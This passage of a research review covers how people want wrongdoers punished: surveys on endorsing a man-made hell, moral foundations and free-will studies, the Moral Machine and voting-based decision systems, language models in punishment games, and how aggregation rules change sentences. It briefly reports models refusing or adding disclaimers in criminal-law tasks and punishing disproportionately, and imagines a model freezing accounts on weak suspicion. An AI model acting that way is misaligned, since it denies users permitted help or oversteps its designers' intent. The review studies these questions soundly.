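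Many people who believe in hell evidently don't think people should create one. In 2014, 58% of American adults believed in hell, according to Pew Research Center's *Belief in Hell*, but no more than a fifth of the Americans surveyed on Prolific agreed that people should create it. Prolific's panel is unusually secular, which probably explains part of the difference.

Agreeing with the first statement also means different things depending on a person's beliefs. An atheist who agrees wants something new to exist. A believer has to imagine that God's hell is missing, and might agree only to affirm that hell is just. Another believer might disagree because they think judgment belongs to God alone. Althaus and colleagues expect most believers to regard a man-made hell as blasphemous, and they know of no serious theologian who has proposed one. Strong faith could therefore make a person more or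 less likely to agree, which may be one reason why the countries' answers don't follow a religious pattern.

Among individuals, religious devotion did correlate with wanting hell. Agreement with creating hell had a rank correlation of 0.34 with agreement with the statement "I'll do for my religion more than any of its other followers would do". The strongest correlation, 0.37, was with the view that society should always adhere to the participant's core principles, whether or not other people agree. The correlation with belief in sources of absolute truth that nobody should ever doubt was 0.32. The correlation with sadism was 0.25, measured with a questionnaire that the researchers chose because it doesn't mention anyone deserving to suffer.

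These links fit the essay's argument that fanatical and cruel people are more likely to want endless punishment. But people who tend to agree with any statement would produce some of the same correlation, because participants expressed both fanaticism and the wish for hell by agreeing with statements. Pooling the six countries would strengthen this effect if people in some countries agree more readily than people in others. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in people's rankings. If a designer could exclude every sadist and fanatic, some of the remaining people would probably still want endless punishment.

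### A settled wish or an angry answer

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of torturing Hitler until every moment feels like an infinity in hell, but he insists he would never want to act on it. In a hurried online survey, someone with his feelings might give the same answers as someone who would really build the system. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that many participants may have read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answered to express strong disapproval.

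Research on punishment gives some reason to suspect that anger influenced the answers. How severely people want to punish depends on how much harm they see and how outraged they are, according to *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013). *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model* examines the theory that people's quick reaction is retributive, and that they consider aims such as deterrence only if slower thinking overrides it. If the theory is right, a survey that people rush through for money would mostly record the quick reaction. The answers could still be sincere, since some people would choose "Forever" even after thinking it over.

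A better survey could separate the two, most simply by asking the same people again a few weeks later. Someone who chooses "Forever" in March and "Years" in April doesn't have a settled wish for endless pain. The survey could also question some participants just after they had read about an atrocity and others after they had read something dull. A large difference between the groups would suggest that much of the headline figure reflects a passing mood.

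Participants should also have other penalties to choose from. Many Americans who accept the death penalty prefer life imprisonment when a pollster offers it, and some people who endorse hell might likewise settle for a long prison term or a painless death. Describing particular offenders would help too, as it did in Hood's Malaysian survey, because a participant who says that 7% of humanity deserves endless punishment might struggle to say which people they mean.

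Participants' motives also matter, and Althaus and colleagues suspect that some in Pakistan saw hell as a deterrent. Researchers could test this by asking about a hell that nobody on earth would ever learn of, much as Crockett's experiment used hidden punishments. OscarD, who found the results troubling, proposed letting people who consistently endorsed endless punishment talk to a chatbot that would ask about their reasons and gently nudge them towards views more averse to suffering. This would show how easily their views change, although people can firmly hold a view that a skilled arguer could talk them out of.

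An AI designer would find it especially useful to know whether these participants would object to a rule forbidding any AI to inflict endless pain. Their answers would help distinguish people who were only venting, who would probably accept the rule, from people who meant it, who would feel they had lost something.

Such tests matter less if an AI acts on people's first answers. Althaus and colleagues point out that a powerful enough AI could make carrying out a preference as quick and abstract as answering a survey. An angry answer could then do as much harm as a considered one, unless the designers made the AI wait and ask again.

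## Moral questionnaires: how differences in moral concerns relate to punishment

Surveys can cover only a few crimes, so an AI would often have to guess how people view other offences, perhaps from their general moral values. Someone who cares a lot about loyalty, for example, might punish a traitor more harshly than someone who cares mainly about suffering. Psychologists have measured such values in many countries, and some have tested whether these values predict how much people want to punish. The links are mostly modest, and at least one is positive for some offences and negative for others.

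### From five moral concerns to six

In 2004, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory, the idea that people everywhere are capable of several kinds of moral concern, which cultures develop to different degrees. The original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which means avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination. Researchers call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

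The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items. Half ask how relevant something is to judging right and wrong, such as whether a person did something disgusting. The other half ask whether people agree with moral statements. The questionnaire often performed poorly outside the West, and its fairness items mixed two different ideas. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, therefore wrote a new one. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

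The new questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality. If two people share a bonus and one did twice the work, equality means splitting it evenly, while proportionality means giving that person twice as much. People can value both. The correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.21 across countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

Atari and colleagues tested 116 statements on 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and kept 50. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and kept 36 of those statements, six for each concern. A final study of 1,410 people added Canada, bringing the total to 25 populations. Participants rated how well each statement described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

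### Which countries score high and low

The table shows the two highest and two lowest national averages among the 19 countries. The last column shows how often people in some country answered a statement differently from people elsewhere with the same underlying level of concern. Researchers usually accept up to 25%.

| Concern | Highest | Lowest | Inconsistent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Egypt 4.38, Nigeria 4.32 | Japan 3.03, Peru 3.62 | 5.3 |
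| Equality | Egypt 3.56, Morocco 3.36 | Japan 2.27, New Zealand 2.61 | 21.9 |
| Proportionality | Egypt 4.37, Russia 4.27 | Japan 3.14, New Zealand 3.61 | 11.4 |
| Loyalty | Egypt 4.42, Saudi Arabia 4.20 | Japan 2.66, New Zealand 3.22 | 24.6 |
| Authority | Nigeria 4.21, Egypt 4.18 | Japan 2.67, New Zealand 3.48 | 16.7 |
| Purity | Egypt 4.19, Saudi Arabia 3.98 | Ireland 2.51, Chile 2.54 | 39.5 |

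Purity fails the test and loyalty barely passes it. Some of the largest gaps between countries are in purity, so those gaps are among the least reliable.

Egypt scores higher than Japan on all six concerns, including equality and authority, which might be expected to conflict. Egyptians may care more about all six, or Japanese participants may avoid the top of the scale. The consistency test can't distinguish these explanations, because a habit that lowers every answer equally produces the same scores as weaker concern. The proportionality scores are harder to interpret as a result. Egypt ranks first on proportionality and Japan last, but Japanese participants favoured it more strongly relative to their other concerns. Their proportionality score was 0.41 above their average of 2.73 across all six concerns, while the Egyptian score was 0.19 above an average of 4.18.

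Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) are more optimistic about the older questionnaire. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, they tested a short version in 30 societies and found that answers fell into the same five groups in WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Atari and colleagues object that dividing the world into two kinds of society hides differences within each. Even if the five groups are universal, a score of 4 in one country may not be equivalent to a score of 4 in another.

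### Deserving a raise and deserving a sentence

Proportionality is the moral concern that bears most directly on punishment. Atari and colleagues describe it as a concern that rewards and punishments should match a person's effort, merit or guilt. When applied to crime, this is close to retributivism, and it limits punishment as well as requiring it. Sentencing a burglar to ten years in prison for stealing a television would violate proportionality, and so would letting him off.

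However, the questionnaire mostly measures views about pay. Only one of the six proportionality statements mentions punishment, and it is about feeling good when cheaters are caught and punished. It is also one of the two statements most weakly connected to the underlying concern, with a loading (a measure of that connection) of 0.29, compared with 0.72 for the statement that hard-working people should end up with more money. Egyptians and Russians may score high because they think hard-working people should earn more, so their scores are weak evidence of how long they would imprison a thief.

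### Wrongs against the group and against purity

Concern for loyalty, authority and purity can widen the range of acts that people consider wrong. Someone who cares only about harm and fairness will usually look for a victim who has suffered or been cheated, while someone who also cares about purity may condemn an act without one. Atari and colleagues cite research by Shweder and colleagues among Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death.

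Silver (2017), in *Moral Foundations, Intuitions of Justice, and the Intricacies of Punitive Sentiment*, tested how differences in moral concerns affect punishment. She asked 915 American adults to choose a penalty, from no punishment to life in prison, for each of nine acts. Three acts, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint, harmed individuals. Another three, such as leaking government secrets or defacing Mount Rushmore, were against a group. The other three violated standards of bodily purity: smoking crack cocaine, performing oral sex for money, and having consensual sex with one's own 20-year-old daughter.

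The answers fell into these three groups, although the incest item fitted its group weakly. The groups were also distinct from general support for harsh policies, such as wider use of the death penalty. As Silver expected, different moral foundations were related to different kinds of punitiveness. So someone can be lenient towards robbers and severe towards drug users. This may help explain why people in Newman's six-country survey agreed about the seriousness of robbery but not of homosexuality. If an AI measured punitiveness by averaging the penalties people chose, its ranking of societies would depend on how many purity offences the designer included.

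A high purity score doesn't necessarily mean a person wants anyone punished. Two of the statements that best measure purity in the new questionnaire describe chastity as an important virtue and express admiration for people who wait until marriage. Someone could agree with both as ideals for their own life and still oppose any penalty for people who live differently. An AI that treated purity scores as support for punishment would turn preferences about one's own life into external preferences.

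### From values to punitiveness

Silver and Silver (2017), in *Why are conservatives more punitive than liberals?*, surveyed two samples of 1,464 and 1,025 people. People who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity (the "binding" foundations) had more punitive attitudes, and people who cared more about harm and fairness had less punitive ones. Silver and Silver argue that the binding foundations lead people to see crime as an attack on society, while concern about harm and fairness leads them to consider the welfare of offenders as well as victims. On this view, conservatism and punitiveness are linked partly because both come from the same moral concerns. *The Interrelation of Punitiveness, Morality, and Socio-demographics*, a University of Gothenburg study, replicated the basic pattern with 133 participants.

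The size of the link depends on what researchers mean by punitive. In *Investigating Relationships Between Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge*, Wang, Law and colleagues (2026) gave 299 people the older moral questionnaire and two scales about revenge. One measured support for society punishing offenders to get even with them, and the other measured participants' own vengefulness. The table shows the correlations.

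| | Society should get even | Personal vengefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Care and fairness | 0.01 | −0.21 |

People with strong binding values were more likely to want society to get even, but they were no more vengeful themselves. A habit of agreeing with every statement can't easily explain the 0.37 association, because that habit should also have linked concern for care and fairness with getting even.

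With a correlation of 0.37, someone whose binding score is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about half a point higher than average on the seven-point scale for getting even. People with identical binding scores would still differ considerably on that scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

After Wang and colleagues controlled for the other foundations and for demographics, people who valued fairness more were, surprisingly, more supportive of society getting even. The researchers suspect that the fairness items partly captured proportionality. This is plausible, but the older fairness scale correlates only 0.20 with the new measure of proportionality, compared with 0.33 for equality. Repeating the study with the new questionnaire would test this directly.

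The pattern also changed when the questions concerned a particular crime. In a second study, 852 participants read that a victim's friends had taken revenge for a sexual assault, either by attacking the perpetrator or by exposing him online. People who cared more about harm and fairness found the revenge more justified (correlations of 0.18 and 0.17), although they had been less vengeful in the first study. Binding values were almost unrelated to whether people thought the revenge was justified, but people with stronger binding values blamed the victim more. An AI that learned from the general scales that people who care about harm and fairness oppose revenge would have predicted their judgments of this case wrongly.

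None of these studies compared countries, and there is little evidence about whether the same links hold in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Findings from Atari and colleagues are a reason not to assume that they do. Studies of punitiveness usually divide moral concerns into individualizing and binding ones, but the six concerns formed two clusters in only three of the 19 countries (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru) and a single cluster in the other 16. Even in Peru, the smaller cluster combined equality, an individualizing concern, with purity, a binding one. A combined "binding" score may therefore mean much less in Egypt or Nigeria than it does in the United States.

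### Belief in free will

Belief in free will may also influence punitiveness, because it seems easier to say that wrongdoers deserve to suffer if they chose what they did. Martin, Rigoni and Vohs (2017), in *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment*, analysed answers from 65,111 adults in 46 countries to the World Values Survey of 2005–2009. They measured belief in free will with two ten-point questions, one about how much choice and control people had over their lives and the other about whether people shape their own fate.

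People with stronger beliefs in free will were more supportive of severe punishment for criminals. Each extra point on the free will scale went with 0.07 more points of support, so people with the strongest and weakest beliefs in the same country would differ by only about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The link held whether a country's government was honest or corrupt. About 11% of the variation in support for punishment was between countries, so most of the disagreement was again between people in the same country.

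Belief in free will was less consistently linked to condemning unethical acts. In countries with moderately or very honest institutions, people who believed more in free will were less tolerant of tax cheating, benefit fraud, fare dodging and bribery. Martin and colleagues detected no such link in countries with levels of corruption like those in Iran, Moldova and Rwanda. They suggest that people there may see these acts as a response to circumstances, or as sensible, rather than as a sign of bad character.

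The measures are weak. The two free will questions were only loosely related, and one of them may capture how much freedom a person's circumstances allow. The punishment question asked whether severely punishing criminals is essential to democracy, but someone might want harsh sentences and still think they have nothing to do with democracy. Martin and colleagues found the same link when they analysed democracies and other countries separately, which makes it less likely that the wording produced the result.

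The survey also can't show whether belief in free will makes people punitive, since people who want to punish may come to believe in free will because it justifies punishment. Experiments have produced conflicting results. Shariff and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, found that learning about the brain's role in behaviour reduced support for retributive punishment. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that changing people's general beliefs about free will has little or no effect on how they judge a wrongdoer. In their view, people judging a burglar consider whether he had a choice, not whether humans in general have free will.

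In *Not That Important Why You Did It*, Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025) found that the causes of an offender's behaviour mattered less for blame and punishment among people from interdependent cultures, which emphasise relationships over individual independence. So even if people in these cultures attribute a crime more to the offender's circumstances, they won't necessarily be more lenient.

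### Rival accounts of moral concerns

Some psychologists doubt that the foundations are separate concerns. Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that all moral judgment is about harm, and that someone who wants to punish consensual incest believes it hurts somebody. The difference is important for an AI because evidence that nobody suffered could remove the wish to punish if it depends on a belief about harm, but might change nothing if purity matters to the person in its own right.

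Atari and colleagues reply that theories with a single moral concern don't explain why humans should have only one. They also point out that the relationships among moral concerns vary from country to country. Their new questionnaire accounted for an average of 37% of the variation in 30 other psychological measures, compared with 30% for the old one. This supports using the questionnaire for prediction, but it doesn't rule out that people who care about purity also see hidden harm in impure acts. None of the 30 measures involved sentencing an offender.

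Oliver Curry and colleagues propose another list of moral concerns, based on the idea that morality is a set of ways to cooperate. It covers family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Atari and colleagues object that the list leaves out purity, which matters greatly in many non-Western societies. But the list does include property, which is not among the six foundations, although ownership is a candidate for a future one. On Curry's list, burglary is an obvious violation of property, whereas in moral foundations theory it has to count as a mixture of harm and unfairness. The choice of theory could therefore affect which offences an AI recognises as important.

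### What the scores could tell an AI

Suppose an AI had to recommend a sentence for a burglar and knew only that the local people scored high on proportionality and authority. It might reasonably predict that they would object to letting him go unpunished or to a sentence far out of proportion to the burglary. But it could not choose between six months and six years, because people who agree that punishment should fit the crime can still disagree about which sentence fits. The scores also wouldn't show whether these people would accept mediation or trust a machine to decide.

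Moral questionnaires could help the designers decide what else to ask. High purity scores would be a reason to ask whether people want drug use or sex work punished at all before asking how severely. High loyalty scores would be a reason to ask about leaks and treason separately from theft. The designers could also use a questionnaire to help explain a disagreement they had already found. But if two groups choose different sentences for the same burglar, their scores can't determine which group's answer the AI should follow.

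## Systems already built from public judgments and how they treat wrongdoers

A designer can ask people directly what a machine should do instead of guessing from their general values. The largest project to do this was about self-driving cars, and its participants gave criminals less protection than dogs. Other researchers then used the answers to build a working decision system. Language models learn from human judgments less directly, and tests of how they treat wrongdoers have produced inconsistent results.

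### Forty million decisions about a runaway car

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicks the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

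A full session had 13 accidents. The software built them at random from 20 characters, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. It also varied whether pedestrians crossed on a green or a red signal. Randomizing the scenarios let the researchers isolate the effect of one feature by comparing how often people spared characters with and without it, averaged over everything else. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points, so visitors choosing between young and elderly characters spared the young about three times in four.

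The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next strongest was a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally over those who crossed on red. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) rounds the difference between these two groups' chances of being spared to 0.3 in one place and 0.4 in another, so visitors spared those crossing legally in roughly 65–70% of such choices.

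This may not be a punishment preference. Some visitors may have thought that jaywalkers deserve worse treatment, but others may have thought that people who obey a signal should be able to rely on it, or that whoever took the risk should bear it. Hardly anyone would choose death as the penalty for jaywalking, but the website didn't offer a lesser penalty.

The treatment of the criminal looks more like a judgment about the person. Awad and colleagues estimated how often visitors spared each character when it was alone on one side, compared with an ordinary adult man or woman. Visitors spared a girl 15 percentage points more often and a cat 16 points less often. The criminal ranked between the dog and the cat, below every other human character.

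That ranking comes from accidents involving randomly chosen groups, so it doesn't show what share of visitors would save one dog over one criminal. The gaps are fairly small, probably because a lone character often faced a larger group that most visitors would have saved whoever that character was.

The label "criminal" didn't specify a crime. Visitors couldn't know whether he had shoplifted or murdered someone, or whether he had already served his sentence. Some may have wanted him to suffer for what he did, and others may have expected him to hurt someone else. The researchers included characters like him mainly to make the scenarios less repetitive. They classed him and the homeless person as having low "social value", but stressed that this was a common perception they did not endorse. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, gave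 "prioritizing dogs over criminals" as an example of the unethical actions the public suggests.

### Where people protect the law-abiding most

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with some French influence. The Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and the Southern one had an especially strong preference for sparing women, but all three favoured law-abiding pedestrians to about the same extent.

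People favoured law-abiding pedestrians more in richer countries and in countries with a stronger rule of law. Awad and colleagues suggest that people elsewhere tolerate jaywalkers more because they are used to seeing others break rules without much consequence. Clusters can still have similar averages because each contains a mix of countries; Japan and Pakistan, for instance, are in the same cluster.

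By contrast, when Herrmann and colleagues ran a public goods game in 16 cities, they detected no link between the rule of law and the punishment of free riders. This may be because a free rider cheats the other players, while a jaywalker breaks an official rule, and official rules may matter less to people who don't expect the state to enforce them. If so, an AI that learned about rule-breaking from traffic dilemmas could misjudge how the same people feel about cheats.

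### Who answered, and how much each country counts

The participants were people who chose to visit the website. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. A disproportionate share came from the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. More religious participants were less inclined to favour the law-abiding, by about eight percentage points for each standard deviation of religiosity, so a more religious sample might have spared jaywalkers more often.

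Awad and colleagues checked the American results by reweighting the answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much, which suggests that the sample's imbalance in those four characteristics had little effect on the other preferences. But the check assumes that people who play an online game about car crashes think like demographically similar people who don't. They did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

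Awad and colleagues also considered how much each country should count. Leaving the data unweighted gives the most influence to the countries with the most visitors. Counting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as China. Weighting by population avoids both problems but gives most of the influence to a few very large countries. They called each option "both justifiable and open to criticism" and left the data unweighted. The choice probably matters less for jaywalkers, whom the three clusters treated similarly, than for elderly people.

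The researchers warned that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, and that preferences might change once real cars had killed identifiable people. They also pointed out that sparing the young, one of the public's strongest preferences, conflicted with a German ethics commission's 2017 decision that self-driving cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age.

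### From 1.3 million voters to one decision

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine data to build a system that chooses whom a car should spare. They had 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters.

The system describes each possible outcome by 23 features, such as how many characters of each type are involved and whether they are crossing legally. It then fits a set of weights to each voter's choices. An outcome's score for a voter is the sum of its features multiplied by that voter's weights. If β stands for the weights, and x and z for the features of two outcomes, then

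P(voter prefers x to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The function Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as x's score rises further above the other.

A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance. In a new case, the system scores each option with the average weights and picks the highest. The researchers describe this last step as a vote, and they proved that all the common voting rules would produce the same winner once the weights have been averaged, so the averaging decides the outcome.

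In 3,000 test cases with two options, the averaged model agreed with a fuller vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. The average is therefore a good summary of the individual models, but those models may describe the voters poorly. Each voter made only about 14 choices, which is very little information for setting 23 weights. In a simulation with just ten features and 30 choices per voter, the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 choices may be too few to model each voter accurately. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, which predicted people's choices better by assuming all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

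The paper doesn't list the system's average weights, but invented ones that follow the Moral Machine's ranking show how it would treat a criminal in the road. Suppose that sparing a man is worth 1.0, a dog 0.4 and a criminal 0.3. A group gains 0.5 if it is crossing on green and loses 0.5 if it is crossing on red.

| The car must choose between | Scores | It spares |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal and a man, no signals | 0.3 and 1.0 | The man |
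| A criminal and a dog, no signals | 0.3 and 0.4 | The dog |
| Two criminals and a dog, no signals | 0.6 and 0.4 | The criminals |
| A criminal on green and a man on red | 0.8 and 0.5 | The criminal |

With these weights, the car would kill a lone criminal to save a dog every time. Visitors to the website disagreed about whom to save, but the system always picks the option with the higher score, so a slight average preference becomes a fixed rule.

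The average can also go against most voters. Suppose six voters in ten value the criminal above the dog by 0.2, while the other four value the dog above the criminal by 0.5. The average difference is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.08, so the car saves the dog even though most voters would save the criminal. The model also gives larger weights to people whose choices are more consistent, so someone who always sacrifices criminals would have more influence than someone who usually spares them.

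A designer could also change the result without changing any votes, by removing the "criminal" feature so that the system treats the criminal as an ordinary man. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether features such as gender and profession should count. They also intended the vote only for cases that the law leaves open, so a law against considering criminal records would override the public's ranking.

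### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed that a system that averages people's weights generally sides with a minority in less than the proportionate share of cases that might be expected of a fair system. They imagined a population of two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same views, and asked how often the averaged system sides with the smaller group when the two disagree. Such a minority could include people who would never give a criminal's life less weight.

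The share of disputes a minority wins depends on how far its views are from the majority's as well as on the groups' sizes. Under the model's assumptions, a 30% minority that disagrees with the majority on half of all possible cases would win about 26% of the disputes. If it disagreed on five cases in six, it would win about 13%. The people whose views on wrongdoers are furthest from the majority's would therefore lose the most influence.

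This result differs from the dog example, in which four voters in ten got their way, because Feffer and colleagues gave both groups' weights the same overall size. The four voters had much stronger views about the dog and the criminal than the other six. Averaging can therefore favour a minority that cares intensely about one question and still give minorities less than their fair share of influence overall.

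Dishonest answers make matters worse. If members of the majority know roughly how the minority will answer, they can exaggerate their own views in the opposite direction until the average matches what they want. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two sides settle into a stable pair of strategies (a pure Nash equilibrium). In a system that judged wrongdoers, people who wanted harsh treatment could gain by pretending to want even harsher treatment, and their opponents could gain by pretending to want extreme leniency.

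In this two-group model, using the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the incentive to lie, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone was honest. Following one randomly chosen person would, on average, give the minority influence in exact proportion to its size. But chance would then decide how a wrongdoer is treated, and Feffer and colleagues note that economists have long considered this too arbitrary for important decisions.

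Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real populations don't divide into two uniform groups. They simplified to expose a flaw in the method, and they argue that more variety within the groups would not remove it. They suggest that people who disagree this deeply may need to talk to each other as well as vote.

### Whose opinions language models express

A language model's opinions come from its training text and from later training by its developer, not from a vote. Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied whose views these models reflect in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. By default, the model they tested gave answers closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

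More recent tests find a similar tilt. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) used 94 of those questions to compare models with public opinion in India and the United States, and found that all the global models were closer to American opinion. Models built for Indian languages did no better, and prompts designed to bring out Indian views made little difference. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched its six closest countries about equally well, as if it expressed an average of their views. Neither result shows how a model would answer on the death penalty, since a model can be close to a country's opinion overall and far from it on one question.

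Two AI companies have asked the public for guidance more directly. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and used their judgments to revise some of its published rules for model behaviour. Neither project set out to measure how severely people want wrongdoers punished. The results may affect how a chatbot talks to someone who wants revenge on a flatmate, but they don't show what sentence people think a burglar should get.

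Bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to 52 language models from 2023 and 2024, all now obsolete. Humans favoured law-abiding pedestrians by 0.3 to 0.4 on the study's scale, while versions of GPT-4 scored 0.6 and most versions of GPT-4o scored 0.8, which means sparing the law-abiding about 90% of the time. Updates could also change a model's score abruptly. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.7, but its successors scored about zero.

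*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come steadily closer to human preferences. A model that matched those preferences perfectly would also rank a criminal below a dog, so the trend is encouraging only if the aim is to copy the public.

### Language models in punishment games

Economic games test what a model does when it must give up points to punish someone, although a model couldn't have spent those points anyway. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated players, run on four models, with 1,017 people in a third-party punishment game. One player divided 30 points between himself and another. An onlooker with 10 points could then give up some of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

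People punished more when the division was more unequal and less when punishing cost more. The models punished more often than people, and their punishment generally varied less with the price. It jumped when the divider kept 16 points instead of 15 and stayed high when he kept more. The models would therefore often take everything from someone who kept one point more than half, which few people who believe in proportionate punishment would accept.

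The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, behaved more like people than the other two did. A small change to the instructions, asking the models to rate their emotions before deciding, made them punish more, as it did with people. Liu and colleagues conclude that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler possibility is that a question about feelings leads a model to write as an angry person would.

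*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared simulated players in group games with the results of a human study. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the simulated players' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Simulated players who contributed more tended to be punished more, much like the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities, including Muscat and Athens. But this pattern reversed at some model sizes and changed with the wording, so it doesn't show that the models had picked up the habits of people in those cities.

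*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 11 models in a similar game. In the typical model, players bought punishment in 97% of runs. Contributions tended to fall further in models whose players spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84), though players may have done some of that spending in response to falling contributions. Players in two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished.

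By contrast, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found models less punitive than people. Its players could reward or punish one another. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, but no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward, and some never punished. Llama-3.3-70B still sustained average contributions of 18.7 tokens, slightly above the human figure of 18.3. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the availability of rewards may explain much of the difference. A developer who tested a model only in games where players could punish but not reward could conclude that it was vindictive, even if it would mostly reward others when given the choice.

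### Courtrooms, languages and conduct

Tests on legal cases are closer to the decisions a sentencing tool would make. *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) describes giving GPT-4o a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges and a group of law students had decided in an earlier experiment. The model behaved more like the students, applying the law more mechanically than the judges did. Whether that is a fault depends on what people want from a judge, since a mechanical judge may be less open to prejudice but may also miss reasons for mercy.

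*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulated jurors who chose a charge before and after reading a statement from the defendant. The simulated jurors often treated remorse as evidence of guilt and chose a more serious charge. Twelve Americans without legal training who judged 25 of the cases leaned the same way. The human sample is tiny, but the similarity between the model's judgments and people's is a concern for anyone who wants an AI to promote restoration, which depends on offenders admitting what they did.

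The language of a conversation can also change how a model responds. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the same model reached different moral judgments in different languages, though its stated reasoning was fairly similar. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models playing a public goods game cooperated more at first in English than in Vietnamese, and their cooperation often fell faster in Vietnamese. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) gave models extracts from criminal rulings in four languages and found that the language they answered in affected how often they refused to help or added disclaimers. Most of the texts were machine translations, which may explain some of the differences.

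None of these three experiments measured whether a model would give the same burglar a longer sentence in one language than in another. Even if one did, the difference might not reflect what speakers of those languages want. *One Model, Many Morals* compared models' judgments with those of native speakers, and the two generally matched best in English.

Developers therefore cannot safely assume that a model will act on the weighting of human opinion they choose. For example, a developer might train a model to give the population-weighted answer to every survey question about crime, then find that it freezes accounts on much weaker suspicion than those answers would justify. To detect this, the developer would have to test the model's decisions about suspects as well as its opinions.

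## How different aggregation rules turn the same answers into different penalties

Even if developers could make an AI follow people's answers exactly, they would still have to decide how to combine them. In the example below, the same hundred answers about one burglar lead to anything from no prison to almost eight years, depending on the rule.

### A hundred answers about one burglar

In this invented example, members of three societies say how many years a burglar should spend in prison. The numbers are chosen so that the aggregation rules produce different penalties.

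| Society | Members | Preferred prison term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 say 0 years, 20 say 2 |
| B | 30 | 10 say 2 years, 20 say 5 |
| C | 10 | 6 say 5 years, 4 say 40 |

Altogether, 40 people say 0 years, 30 say 2, 26 say 5 and 4 say 40. Five simple rules give five different sentences.

| Rule | Calculation | Sentence in years |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The most common answer | 0 |
| Overall median | The middle of all 100 answers | 2 |
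| Overall mean | 350 years in total, divided by 100 | 3.5 |
| Median of society medians | The middle of 0, 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Mean of society means | The average of 0.67, 4 and 19 | 7.9 |

Plurality keeps the burglar out of prison even though 60 of the 100 people want him there, because those 60 disagree about how long he should serve. The result depends on how the questionnaire groups the answers. If the options had been "none", "one to five years" and "more than five years", 56 people would have chosen the middle one and he would have gone to prison.

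The mean is very sensitive to a few extreme answers. The four people who want 40 years account for 160 of the 350 years, or 46%. Without them, the mean would be just under 2 years. One of them could raise the mean from 3.5 to 5 years by answering 190 instead of 40.

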